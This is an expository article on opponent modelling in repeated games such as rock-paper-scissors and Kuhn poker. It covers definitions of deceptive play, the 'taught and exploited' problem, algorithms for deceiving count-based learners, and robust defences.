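# Deceptive play against agents that model their opponents, and opponent modelling that withstands it

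## Modelling an opponent: the basic ideas

Opponent modelling means using another agent's past actions to predict what it will do, and choosing one's own actions accordingly. The idea is nearly as old as game theory. In fictitious play, proposed by George Brown in 1951, each player counts the other's past moves and plays the best response to their observed frequencies. Chess programmers later took up opponent modelling because their standard method assumed a flawless opponent, while real opponents have weaknesses that a program can exploit. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) describes applications in poker, robot soccer and automated negotiation.

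The modeller is the agent that predicts its opponent's behaviour. Its opponent model is a function that takes the history of play and returns an estimate of how the opponent will act, or of what kind of opponent it is. A model can be wrong because the modeller has too little data, but errors that the opponent deliberately causes are a different and harder problem.

### Strategies and guarantees in rock-paper-scissors

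In rock-paper-scissors, both players choose at the same moment. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock. The winner gains a point, the loser loses one, and a tie is worth nothing. The game is zero-sum because one player's gain always equals the other's loss. It becomes a repeated game when the same two players play many rounds and add up their points. The benchmark in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) runs for 1,000 rounds, and from the second round onward the players have earlier moves to learn from.

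A player using a pure strategy makes the same move every round. A player using a mixed strategy assigns a probability to each move and draws a new move at random each round. The best response to an opponent's strategy is the strategy that scores the most against it. If the opponent always throws rock, the best response is always to throw paper, which wins one point per round.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, each of which is a best response to the other. Rock-paper-scissors has exactly one, in which both players throw each move a third of the time. A player who plays this way wins, loses and ties equally often whatever the opponent does, and so averages zero. No strategy can guarantee more, because the opponent could play this way too. Zero is the game's minimax value, the highest average a player can guarantee. In any two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees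 the minimax value.

Other strategies fall short of this guarantee. A strategy's exploitability is how far below the minimax value an opponent who knows the strategy can push its average payoff. If a player throws rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each, their exploitability is 0.25, since an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. The even mix has an exploitability of zero.

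Mixing evenly, the equilibrium strategy, averages zero against a champion and also against someone who always throws rock, even though a player who noticed the habit could win a point every round. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, illustrate this with the human championships, which equilibrium players never win. The winner of the 2005 event in Toronto, which had 495 entrants, credited reading his competitors' minds. Shoham and his co-authors admit that the example is partly a joke, and they expect two players who meet for long enough to drift towards equilibrium anyway. In a more serious example from computer poker, Johanson and Bowling (2009) report in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* that, in two successive years, the competition event that ranked programs by total winnings went to programs that lost to some of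 their rivals but took enough from the weakest ones to make up for it.

### Three ways to build a model

Shoham and colleagues describe a general loop in which a player starts with some model of the opponent, plays a best response to it, observes what the opponent does, updates the model and repeats. Fictitious play uses the simplest model, the observed frequency of each move. If the opponent has thrown rock, scissors, paper, rock, paper, the estimated frequencies are 0.4 for rock, 0.4 for paper and 0.2 for scissors, and the best response is paper, with an expected gain of 0.2. Five throws are little evidence, and *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) uses a longer record of 100 rounds, with 25 rocks, 60 papers and 15 scissors. Against those frequencies, scissors wins 60 rounds in 100 and loses 25, for an average gain of 0.35 points a round.

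The same paper considers an opponent who plays rock, paper and scissors in strict rotation. Every move is predictable, but a tally of the throws settles at a third each, as it would for an equilibrium player, so simple counting reveals nothing to exploit. The usual repair is to keep separate tallies for different situations, such as each possible outcome of the previous round. The number of tallies grows quickly as the model takes more rounds into account. A round has nine possible outcomes, so a model that conditions on the last three rounds needs 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 tallies, and a match of 1,000 rounds supplies an average of fewer than 1.5 observations per tally. The model therefore has to condition on enough history to capture the pattern, but not so much that the match ends before it has enough data to be useful.

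When time is short, a modeller can start from a list of types instead. A type is a rule that gives the probability of each move by one kind of opponent after any history. The modeller assigns each type a prior probability and updates it by Bayes' rule after each observed move, multiplying it by the probability that this type would have made the move, then rescaling so that the probabilities of all types sum to one.

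An example from Shoham and colleagues shows how fast this can be. Suppose the modeller gives probability 1/2 to an opponent who mixes evenly throughout. The other half goes to a family of opponents who throw rock for the first *k* rounds and then mix evenly, with probability 1/4 for *k* = 2, 1/8 for *k* = 3, and so on. The opponent opens with rock, which the even mixer does with probability 1/3 and every member of the rock family does with certainty. Multiplying by the prior probabilities gives 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 for the even mixer and 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 for the rock family, which rescale to 1/4 and 3/4. After this single throw, the chance of another rock in the next round is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 1/3 = 5/6, and paper is worth 0.75 points in expectation.

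This speed depends on the list. Suppose the opponent in the example always throws paper. The first paper rules out the whole rock family, so the even mixer gets probability 1 and keeps it. A hundred papers in a row would be extremely improbable for an even mixer, but Bayes' rule only compares the types on the list, and no entry stands for "none of these". Albrecht and Stone describe this as a standing weakness of the method, since the wrong list can lead to wrong predictions and the probabilities do not reveal the error. Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that a Bayesian player's predictions do converge on the truth if the player's beliefs gave some positive probability to everything that could actually happen. A list that contains only a near match may also be enough, as it was in pursuit game experiments that Albrecht and Stone cite.

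The newest kind of model replaces both tallies and lists with a learned vector, a string of numbers that a neural network computes to summarise the opponent. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues, 2026) describes the common method. One network, the encoder, takes the modeller's own observations and actions and produces the vector. Another, the decoder, predicts something about the opponent from the vector alone, such as its next action. During training the correct answers are available, and the prediction errors are used to adjust both networks. During play the decoder is dropped and the vector becomes an extra input to the modeller's policy. Reinforcement learning has trained the policy to use the vector, and the modeller never explicitly computes a best response.

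What such a vector captures depends on what the training rewards. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games*, trained an encoder to give similar vectors to two records of the same player and dissimilar vectors to records of different players. A simple classifier then identified which of 500 players had produced a new record with 47.9% accuracy in Kuhn poker, where guessing would score 0.2%, and 89.5% in Liar's Dice, a small bluffing game. Recognising players helped little in beating them. When the researchers used the vectors to choose a counter-strategy from a library of 450 for each new opponent in Liar's Dice, the average payoff was 0.351. Always using the strategy with the best average payoff gave 0.343, and a perfect choice for each opponent would have given 0.538, so the vectors achieved about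 4% of the possible improvement. In Leduc poker, a somewhat larger card game, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

All three kinds of model assume that past behaviour is evidence of future behaviour. Fictitious play assumes this directly by treating the opponent as drawing from one fixed mixture. A type may change its play over time, but only according to a rule that the modeller already has. Work on learned vectors normally draws its opponents from a fixed set of unchanging policies, as Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues say of their own and earlier methods. A modeller can loosen the assumption, for example by giving recent moves more weight than old ones, but cannot drop it, because a record with no bearing on the future is useless for prediction.

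The assumption that an opponent will keep playing as it has fails when the opponent is also learning, because the data then come from a succession of different players. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) calls this policy drift. The assumption also fails when the opponent deliberately sets up a habit for the modeller to learn, in order to profit from breaking it. Even an accurate model may be of little use if the opponent's plans depend on what the modeller does. In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, Petran and Edelkamp (2027) trained a program to compete for food on a grid with limited vision, and gave it a module that predicts where its rival is heading. The module gave the program an advantage of 0.31 to 0.52 goals against a new rival that was also after the food, but in the runs where training had gone well, it gave no advantage against a rival that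 tracked the program itself.

### Kuhn poker

Much of the research on deceiving a modeller concerns games with hidden information, which rock-paper-scissors lacks. The smallest standard example is the three-card game that the mathematician Harold Kuhn analysed around 1950 in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*. The deck is a jack, a queen and a king, with the king highest. Each player puts an ante of one chip into the pot and draws a card, and the third card stays face down. The first player may pass or bet one more chip. If the first player bets, the second must call, by matching the bet, or fold and lose the ante. If the first player passes, the second may pass or bet. If both pass, the higher card wins the antes. If the second player bets, the first must call or fold. After a call, the higher card wins and the loser is down two chips.

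Some choices are plainly bad, such as calling with the jack or folding the king. With those excluded, Kuhn found a single equilibrium strategy for the second player and a family of them for the first, each defined by a number *a* between 0 and 1/3.

| Card | First player, opening | First player, facing a bet after passing | Second player, after a pass | Second player, facing a bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
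| Jack | bet with probability *a* | fold | bet with probability 1/3 | fold |
| Queen | pass | call with probability *a* + 1/3 | pass | call with probability 1/3 |
| King | bet with probability 3*a* | call | bet | call |

Betting with the jack is a bluff, since the jack cannot win a showdown. Each of these frequencies leaves the other player with nothing to gain by changing strategy. Suppose the first player holds the queen, has passed, and faces a bet. The second player bets every king and a third of the jacks, so the bet comes from a king three times in four. Calling loses two chips three times in four and wins two chips once in four, for an average loss of one chip. Folding also loses one chip. Calling would be better than folding if the second player bluffed more often, and worse if the second player bluffed less often.

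When both sides play this way, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand. Hoehn, Southey and colleagues (2005), in *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker*, point out that a first player in equilibrium loses the same amount against every opponent who avoids the clearly bad choices, however poorly that opponent bluffs and calls. To win, the first player has to leave equilibrium and exploit a particular weakness.

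### The price of a best response

Suppose a timid second player never bluffs with the jack and always folds the queen to a bet. One best response is to bet every jack and every king, and to fold the queen whenever the timid player bets. This earns 1/6 of a chip per hand, which is 2/9 better than equilibrium play. Against a second player who bluffs with every jack and calls with every queen, the same strategy loses half a chip per hand, 4/9 worse than equilibrium. An opponent who only pretended to be timid, then switched to this second style, would gain twice as much per hand, relative to equilibrium, as the modeller had hoped to.

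In rock-paper-scissors the disproportion is larger. The best response to the opponent with 60 papers in 100 is to throw scissors every time, which earns 0.35 points a round if the record is a good guide. A player who always throws scissors loses a full point a round to anyone who notices. Best responses typically have this weakness, because they use only the moves that do well against one opponent and include no protection against others. Johanson and Bowling call best responses brittle for this reason, and mention two ordinary ways the model behind one can fail, which are that the data may be too few or the opponent may have changed.

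In a short match, a modeller will usually be acting on a rough estimate of its opponent, even when nobody is trying to mislead it. Hoehn and colleagues had a program estimate the second player's two probabilities in Kuhn poker by counting, against opponents who never changed their strategy. The program needed about 200 hands to come close to the maximum possible winnings against a typical opponent, and several hundred against most of the others, though it could do better than equilibrium play much sooner.

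The modeller can choose how far to rely on its model. A greedy policy always plays a best response to the current model, as if the model were right. A conservative policy, such as equilibrium play, is chosen for its worst case. Johanson and Bowling use a simple compromise as a baseline: before each game, toss a biased coin to play the best response with probability *p* and the equilibrium strategy otherwise. Against the paper-heavy opponent, this earns 0.35*p* points a round on average, and its exploitability is *p*. At *p* = 0.2, the modeller gains an average of 0.07 points a round if the model is right and loses an average of 0.2 if the opponent has found the perfect reply.

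The coin reduces the possible gain and the possible loss in the same proportion. If either the model is right or the opponent has the perfect reply ready, exploiting beats equilibrium play in the rock-paper-scissors example only when the model has a better than 74% chance of being right, whatever the value of *p*. In the Kuhn poker example, the threshold is two in three. A modeller can improve the ratio of gain to loss with a hedged response, which gives up a little of the possible gain to reduce the possible loss by more.

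## What counts as deceptive play

A deceiver is an opponent that chooses its behaviour partly to make the modeller mispredict it in a way it can profit from. In the Kuhn poker example, a player who feigns timidity and then starts to bluff is a deceiver, but one who really was timid and later lost patience is not, even though the modeller may see exactly the same hands from both. Two recent attempts to define deceptive play treat this difference in opposite ways. One considers only the payoff from a sequence of actions, while the other considers what the victim comes to believe.

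### A definition by payoffs

*On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies a player who plans against a learner that responds only to the number of times each action has occurred. The main example is fictitious play, which is the right choice against an opponent who draws every move from one fixed distribution. The paper therefore treats the learner as believing that it faces such an opponent. Deceiving the learner means making that belief false and benefiting from the mistake.

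To put a number on the profit they need a standard of honest play. Announcing each move in advance would be honest, but a player who did this in rock-paper-scissors would lose every round. They settle on something less demanding: play is non-deceptive if it follows a fixed mixed strategy that is public knowledge. The other side knows the probabilities but not the individual draws. The most a player can earn this way is the Stackelberg value, the payoff from openly committing to the best fixed mixed strategy and letting the other side best respond. Over a match of *T* rounds, the deception bonus is

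(highest total payoff from any sequence of *T* actions) − *T* × (Stackelberg value per round).

In a two-player zero-sum game, the Stackelberg value equals the minimax value, which is zero in rock-paper-scissors. Everything a player wins from a counting learner in that game is therefore bonus. The bonus is zero in some games and grows in proportion to the length of the match in others.

The formula isolates the profit from deception only when the learner would come to best respond to fixed play, as a learner that uses fictitious play does. Suppose instead that a learner throws rock every round, whatever it sees. Always throwing paper wins a point a round, and it is non-deceptive because a player could announce it beforehand without losing anything. Yet the formula gives a bonus of *T* points, because the Stackelberg value assumes that the other side best responds.

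### A definition by beliefs

Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, start from the victim's beliefs about which type of opponent it faces. In their setting the deceiver reasons at least one step further than the victim and can simulate how the victim will interpret each action. A deceptive policy has to meet three conditions:

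1. The policy earns the deceiver at least as much over the match as any other policy would.
2. During some part of the match, the victim gives another type at least as much probability as the deceiver's true type.
3. The victim acts on this belief to the deceiver's benefit. Ideally one would compare the victim's reward with what a player able to see through the deception would have earned. The victim cannot know that figure, so Alon and colleagues use the difference between the reward it received and the reward it expected.

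They also require the deceiver to create the false belief knowingly. The deceiver's action changes the victim's belief, which changes the victim's policy, and the victim's new actions later benefit the deceiver. A deceiver will accept a lower reward now if the later benefit outweighs the loss. In an example they take from earlier work, a buyer feigns interest in an item it does not want. The seller misjudges the buyer's preferences and offers the item the buyer does want at a lower price.

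The condition on beliefs is easy to meet. A victim that starts with equal probabilities for all types meets it before the first move, because a tie is enough. A victim whose list omits the opponent's type meets it throughout, because it gives that type no probability. The condition on the deceiver's earnings is stricter, and excludes a deceiver who fools the victim but could have earned more by playing honestly. That may suit simulated agents that always maximise reward, but it is an odd test of whether deception took place. The third condition does the most to separate deception from ordinary play.

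### Hard cases

The second player's equilibrium strategy in Kuhn poker includes betting with the jack a third of the time after the first player passes. Ahmadi and colleagues do not count this bluff as deceptive, although they note that earlier work often models deception this way. The second player could publish its bluffing frequency and lose nothing. The belief definition also excludes this bluff. Suppose a player's card is part of its type. A first player who holds the queen and faces a bet assigns the king a probability of 3/4, so its belief favours the wrong type when the bettor holds the jack. But if the first player folds, it loses only the one chip it expected to lose, and thinking harder about the bettor would not help, because 3/4 is the correct probability.

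Ahmadi and colleagues illustrate deception with the pool shark, a strong player who plays badly until someone agrees to play for money. A fixed, public strategy could not achieve this, since nobody would take the bet. The victim also believes the shark is weak, acts on that belief and earns less than expected. Both definitions therefore count the shark as a deceiver, unless the shark spends so many games pretending that honest play would have earned more.

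The definitions differ on whether an opponent who simply changes style is deceptive. The deception bonus does not depend on motive, so a lucky change of style can earn the same bonus as a planned one. Alon and colleagues would exclude the lucky change because the opponent did not intend to create a false belief. The modeller may lose the same amount in both cases, but an unplanned change can help it as easily as hurt it, whereas a deceiver chooses when to change and in which direction. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, therefore ask for safety against deceptive opponents separately from robustness to modelling errors, which include errors from scarce data or a varying opponent. A strategy can be robust to these errors without being safe against a deceptive opponent.

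Randomising to hide one's strategy is not deceptive on either account. If a player uses each of three moves a third of the time and the modeller infers an even mix, the modeller is right. Ahmadi and colleagues call this unpredictability. A player can deceive, however, by pretending to be random. In an ultimatum-game experiment by Alon and colleagues, a sender who planned every offer posed as one who made offers at random, and the receiver stopped refusing low offers because refusals cannot influence a random sender.

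Honest teaching is a bigger problem for the payoff definition, which can count it as deception. In one repeated prisoner's dilemma, both players earn 3 points a round if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and the other player nothing. Defecting is the best response to every fixed mixed strategy, so the Stackelberg value is 1. If a player truthfully announces that it will cooperate for as long as its partner does, a partner who understands this cooperates, and both earn 3. The teacher earns 2 points a round above the Stackelberg value, yet the partner believes nothing false. The deception bonus would therefore class honest reciprocity with deception when the partner recognises that the teacher's cooperation is conditional. This does not happen against fictitious play, Ahmadi and colleagues' main example, because a learner that best responds to past frequencies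 would defect in this game whatever it saw. The belief definition does not have this problem, and Alon and colleagues remark that in cooperative games influencing another player's beliefs often means revealing information.

A player can also harm its partner without deceiving it. If the player openly commits to a policy that leaves its partner a choice between a poor share and nothing, the partner loses out even with a perfectly accurate model of the player. *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2021) covers this case by requiring that opponents have no incentive to use any algorithm that keeps the learner from earning more than a fair value, whether or not that algorithm misleads the learner.

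Some victims have no beliefs to falsify. *Steering Evolution Strategically* (Sandholm, 2015) proposes treating a disease as an opponent that adapts without looking ahead. A doctor might choose a treatment that makes the patient worse at first, so that the virus population evolves into one that medicines can treat effectively. This plan follows the pattern of baiting an opponent and then exploiting it, and one could calculate how much better it does than the best fixed treatment. To apply the belief definition, one would first have to describe natural selection as inference.

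### Opponent shaping and adversarial inputs

Opponent shaping means steering how another agent learns. The best-known method is LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018. An ordinary gradient learner adjusts its own policy parameters θ₁ to raise its payoff V₁(θ₁, θ₂), treating the other agent's parameters θ₂ as fixed. A LOLA learner instead adjusts θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the other agent's predicted learning step, and its update accounts for how that step depends on θ₁.

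This calculation doesn't require the other agent to believe anything false. A shaper can make cooperation worthwhile for a learner by rewarding it, and the learner is then right to cooperate. The LessWrong essay *Opponent shaping as a model for manipulation and cooperation* explains both manipulation and cooperation through this mechanism, and presents a later method, Advantage Alignment, as a simpler and more efficient way to shape opponents. Alon and colleagues describe shaping as direct manipulation because the shaper alters the victim's policy gradients, whereas their own deceiver influences the victim through what it perceives. The two overlap when the victim is a counting learner, because misleading actions also steer its updates. Such steering is deceptive because it leads the learner to expect play that the deceiver does not intend to deliver.

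An adversarial input exploits a fault in how a neural network processes information, and an attacker who knows the network's weights can compute one. Deceptive play can work without such a fault, because the deceiver chooses actions that another type would plausibly have produced. A Bayesian modeller can then weigh the evidence correctly among the types on its list and still reach the wrong conclusion. The distinction is harder to draw when a modeller summarises its opponent with a learned vector, because the opponent's actions are then the network's input. Under one test, the play is deceptive if a modeller that interpreted the same actions correctly would also have reached the false conclusion.

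Ahmadi and colleagues also distinguish their subject from games in which a player misreports its type, commits to a false payoff table, or hides which team it is on. Those deceptions depend on a false commitment or a concealed fact. In the repeated games they study, both players may know all the payoffs, and a player misleads only through its sequence of actions.

### The taught-and-exploited argument

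Sandholm (2007), in *Perspectives on multiagent learning*, urged researchers to consider learning itself strategically in most non-cooperative settings. Later authors credit that paper with the problem of being "taught and exploited". As Ganzfried and Sandholm (2011), in *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, describe it, an opponent plays one way for several rounds to trick the exploiter, then exploits the exploiter in turn. Written out as an argument, it has four premises:

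1. The modeller adapts, so its actions depend on how its opponent has played.
2. The deceiver can predict how the modeller will adapt.
3. The bait, the behaviour that teaches the false lesson, costs the deceiver less than it later gains.
4. The modeller corrects itself too slowly to prevent that gain.

In a zero-sum game, a modeller that plays against such a deceiver scores less than the minimax value and would have done better with a conservative policy.

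Whether deception is profitable depends on both the cost of the bait and how quickly the modeller corrects itself, as the Kuhn poker figures show. Feigned timidity costs the deceiver nothing while the modeller still plays its equilibrium strategy. Once the modeller starts to exploit the timid play, the deceiver loses 2/9 of a chip per hand relative to equilibrium. After the deceiver switches away from timid play, it gains 4/9 of a chip per hand until the modeller corrects itself. The deception is therefore profitable if the modeller takes more than half as many hands to correct itself as the deceiver spent losing. A deceiver who switches as soon as the modeller starts to exploit it can profit even if the correction comes almost immediately.

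A modeller that always plays an equilibrium strategy does not adapt to its opponent, so it gives up every gain that adapting could bring. It can instead keep adapting but restrict how it adapts. Ahmadi and colleagues cite work that characterises the learning rules that hold any opponent to the Stackelberg value and so leave no deception bonus.

An agent can conceal its learning rule to make its adaptation harder to predict, but this is weaker protection. Ahmadi and colleagues give an algorithm that learns to deceive a counting learner whose rule is unknown. Alon and colleagues describe a similar "black-box" approach, in which the deceiver learns by trial how the victim responds. This typically requires many interactions with a victim that does not change how it responds in the meantime. Finding the best deceptive sequence can be computationally intractable even when the deceiver knows the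 rule, but the deceiver only needs a profitable sequence.

Hedged responses limit what a deceiver can gain later. One version that Sandholm describes in the 2015 paper exploits the model as far as possible while ensuring that the worst opponent can push the result at most a chosen amount ε below that of an equilibrium strategy. Damer and Gini, in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, set a similar safety margin and combine it with the modeller's confidence in its prediction. Ge and colleagues argue that in large games, where an exact equilibrium is infeasible to compute, the limit should be the exploitability of the strategy that the player would have used without a model. Such a limit reduces the damage, but the argument still holds because a deceiver that loses nothing by baiting can gain up to ε per game.

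The modeller can instead risk only what the opponent has already given away through bad moves. A deceiver who plays badly as bait then loses at least as much, on average, as it can later win back. In 2011 Ganzfried and Sandholm stated as a proposition that no player could exploit an opponent by leaving equilibrium and still guarantee the minimax value. Their later work reversed this by limiting the risk to what the opponent had given away. In mixed-motive games, where the players' interests only partly conflict, punishment can make deception less rewarding. DiGiovanni and Tewari's algorithm switches to a policy that enforces a fair outcome when it finds evidence of exploitation.

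Two other defences aim to correct the modeller's errors faster. One switches between a greedy policy when the modeller is confident and a conservative policy when it is not. Ge and colleagues judge that methods of this kind cope with modelling errors but may remain open to deceptive opponents. Consistent bait makes a modeller confident, which would explain the weakness. The other defence, which Alon and colleagues propose, looks for behaviour that fits none of the known types. When the victim notices such a mismatch, it stops trusting its model and responds in a way that penalises deception, for example by quitting the game. It can do this without working out what the deceiver is doing. Alon and colleagues concede that a deceiver who reasons further could take the detector into account, but it would then have less freedom to exploit the victim.

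## Deceiving a learner that counts past actions

A player who uses fictitious play is easy to deceive because opponents can predict its next action by counting their own moves. Its best response is always the action with the highest score, which is the total that action would have earned against all the opponent's past moves, and it breaks ties in a fixed order. In Ahmadi and colleagues' formal model, a count-based learner is any rule that maps *c*₁, …, *c*ₖ, the number of times the deceiver has played each of its *k* actions, to a mixed strategy.

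The next choice of a learner that counts past actions depends only on how often the deceiver has played each move, so the order of those moves doesn't affect it. The order can still greatly affect what the deceiver earns, because the learner's reply changes as the counts build up. The deception bonus therefore depends on how well the deceiver can order its moves.

### Ten rounds against a counting learner

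In one of Ahmadi and colleagues' games, the deceiver has two actions, *a* and *b*, and the learner has three. Each cell gives the deceiver's payoff first.

| | Learner plays *a* | Learner plays *b* | Learner plays *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiver plays *a* | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, δ |
| Deceiver plays *b* | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | 0, δ |

The learner wins a round if it matches the deceiver's action and loses if it doesn't. It can instead sit the round out by playing *c*, which earns a reward δ so small that it totals less than one point over the whole match.

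The deceiver cannot earn a positive payoff here by announcing a strategy, so the Stackelberg value is zero. If it announces a clear preference for one action, the learner matches that action and wins on average. If it announces an even mix, the learner sits out and the deceiver gets zero.

Now let the deceiver alternate *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*, against a learner that breaks ties in favour of the leftmost column.

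| Round | Learner's scores for *a*, *b*, *c* | Learner plays | Deceiver plays | Deceiver earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | *a* | *b* | 1 |
| 2 | −1, 1, δ | *b* | *a* | 1 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 2δ | *c* | *b* | 0 |
| 4 | −1, 1, 3δ | *b* | *a* | 1 |

From here the pattern of rounds 3 and 4 repeats. The learner sits out whenever the counts are equal, then backs *b* just as the deceiver returns to *a*. The deceiver earns 6 points in ten rounds, and *T*/2 + 1 points in a match of *T* rounds if *T* is even.

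The deceiver has played each action five times, the same frequencies as the even mix that earns nothing, so all of the profit comes from the order. No other sequence would do better. After the first round, the deceiver can win only by playing the action it has used less often, which narrows the gap between the two counts by one. Each round that narrows the gap must be matched by an earlier round that widened it, and widening the gap never earns anything after the first round.

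### How large the bonus can be

The bonus can be arbitrarily large if payoffs are unbounded, whereas with bounded payoffs it can grow only in proportion to the length of the match. Ahmadi and colleagues show this by giving the deceiver a third action, *c*, which takes a large sum *B* from the learner if the learner is also playing *c*, and otherwise pays both sides nothing. The deceiver first plays *b* and then *a*, which wins two points and makes the counts of those actions equal. The learner then sits out by playing *c*, and the deceiver plays *c* and collects *B*. The learner's score for *c* is now so low that it never sits out again, and the deceiver wins every remaining round, for a total of *B* + *T* − 1. A player who announced its probabilities could give *c* only a very small probability before the learner stopped sitting out, and would earn less than one point over the whole match,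 however large *B* was.

In other games the bonus is zero. In one of their examples, the learner has one action that earns a point whatever the deceiver does and another that earns nothing, so it plays the first throughout. The deceiver can only choose its best reply, and it would earn just as much by announcing that reply in advance.

A deceiver who always takes the best immediate reply may miss nearly all of the available payoff. In a game that Ahmadi and colleagues construct, the deceiver's action *b* earns it 1 point if the learner plays *a* and 100 if the learner plays *b*, while its action *a* earns nothing either way. The best immediate reply is therefore always *b*. But if the deceiver keeps playing *b*, the learner plays *a*, and the deceiver earns only 1 point a round. Each time the deceiver plays *a*, the learner's score for *b* rises just enough to make *b* its next choice. By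 alternating between *a* and *b*, the deceiver earns 0 and 100 in turn, an average of 50.

Alternation works well in both games, but another example shows that short repeating patterns do not always come close to the best result. In this game the deceiver gets a payoff only if the learner plays an action called Done, and the learner does so only when the scores of all its other actions cancel to exactly zero. The deceiver's actions move those scores by different prime numbers, so the scores cancel only after many rounds, and only if the deceiver has played each action a specific number of times. With the primes 11, 13, 17 and 19, the deceiver has just five actions, yet the match must last 12,901 rounds before it can get any payoff.

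### Computing a deceptive sequence

Two actions allow 1,024 different sequences over ten rounds and more than 10³⁰ over a hundred. A deceiver does not have to examine them all, because the learner responds in the same way to every sequence that produces the same counts. Of all the sequences that reach a given set of counts, only the most profitable matters. Let *V*(*c*₁, …, *c*ₖ) be the most that the deceiver can have earned by the time it has played its actions that many times. Its latest move must have been one of the *k* actions, so

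*V*(*c*₁, …, *c*ₖ) = the maximum over *i* of [*V*(*c*₁, …, *c*ᵢ − 1, …, *c*ₖ) + the payoff of action *i* against the learner's reply to those earlier counts].

With the count of *a* written first, the ten-round game has *V*(0, 1) = 1 and *V*(1, 0) = −1. The deceiver can reach the counts (1, 1) by playing *b* then *a*, for a total of 1 + 1 = 2, or *a* then *b*, for a total of −1 + 1 = 0. *V*(1, 1) is the larger total, 2, and the deceiver can ignore the second route.

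This method, called dynamic programming, needs 65 entries for ten rounds with two actions. If the learner has *n* actions, the running time is at most proportional to *k*²*nT*ᵏ. The method is practical for two or three actions, but a 1,000-round match with ten actions would need more than 10²³ entries.

Some learners count only the last *m* rounds. The deceiver must then track which moves are about to drop out of the learner's memory, and the exact method takes time proportional to *k*ᵐ⁺²*nT*. For long memories, Ahmadi and colleagues give a faster algorithm that guarantees half of the best possible total. It divides the match into blocks of *m* rounds, so the learner's play in one block depends only on that block and the one before. The algorithm finds the pair of blocks in which the first fills the learner's memory so that the second earns as much as possible, and the deceiver repeats that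 pair. The best possible sequence must earn at least half its total in either the odd-numbered or the even-numbered blocks, and repeating the pair, with a suitable start, earns at least as much in those blocks.

The guarantee of half the best total assumes that the deceiver's payoffs are never negative, and it can be met without any gain from deception. Suppose a loss in rock-paper-scissors scores 0, a tie 1 and a win 2. A deceiver who can predict the learner's every move earns 2 points a round, but choosing moves uniformly at random already earns half of that on average. Two other algorithms come closer to the optimum in long matches, but their running times grow exponentially with *m*. Whether a fast algorithm can guarantee more than half is an open question.

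The deceiver may not know which rule the learner follows. Suppose it has a list of candidates, all count-based with memory *m*. If the candidates are deterministic, the deceiver can play *m* moves that would draw different replies from two of them, then rule out at least one when it sees the reply. If the learner randomises, this test might need many repetitions. Ahmadi and colleagues instead treat the choice of strategy as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler divides a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. Here, each machine is the pair of blocks that would work best against one candidate rule. The deceiver tries every pair and gradually concentrates on the one that gives the best results, without having to identify the learner's rule.

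This earns half of the best total, minus a loss that grows with the square root of *T* and so matters less in longer matches. The deceiver must be able to clear the learner's memory by repeating a "blank" action *m* times. This action has to give both sides a payoff of zero, and real games do not always have one.

### What computational hardness protects

The exact method becomes slow when the deceiver has many actions, and this appears to be unavoidable against a learner with unlimited memory. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that finding the best sequence against fictitious play is NP-hard, even in zero-sum games. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can find that sequence in every game in polynomial time. Guaranteeing a fixed fraction of the best total, or a shortfall of at most *T*^α for some α below 1, is just as hard.

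Their proof turns the problem of satisfying a logical formula into a game. For each variable in the formula, the deceiver has two actions, one to set it to true and one to set it to false. A final action wins an enormous prize only if the learner makes a particular move, which it does only when the deceiver's earlier actions give an assignment that satisfies the formula. A deceiver that could always find the prize could therefore solve any such problem. An earlier paper, *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024), covered only games that are not zero-sum and showed only that it is hard to tell a best total of *T* from one of *T* − 1.

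This hardness result gives a counting learner little protection. The hard games have many actions and one very large payoff, and the paper leaves open whether zero-sum games with modest whole-number payoffs are hard too. More importantly, a profitable sequence can be easy to find even when the best one is not. In a zero-sum game, a player who can predict the learner's next action earns at least the minimax value every round by playing the best reply to it. In rock-paper-scissors this wins every round, and the player only has to repeat the learner's own calculation.

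### Deception in random games

Ahmadi and colleagues computed the typical bonus from deceiving fictitious play in generated games, with payoffs drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. They averaged each result over 500 games. In one set of experiments they varied the number of actions in 25-round matches, and in another they varied the number of rounds in games with three actions.

The average bonus was much larger in zero-sum games than in games where the two players' payoffs were drawn independently. It rose with the number of actions in zero-sum games but stayed low and fairly flat in the others. In both kinds of game, it grew roughly in proportion to the length of the match. The researchers suggest that games with independent payoffs often have an outcome that suits both players, which a player can reach by announcing its strategy. Such an outcome is more likely when there are more actions.

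These averages combine the gains from luring the learner with those from simply predicting it. Immediate best replies already earn at least the minimax value in a zero-sum game, so some of the zero-sum bonus must come from the learner being deterministic rather than from luring. A learner that randomised would remove that part. The matches were also short, and the games were random tables of numbers, unlike those people actually play, so the comparison between the two kinds of game is more informative than the size of either bonus.

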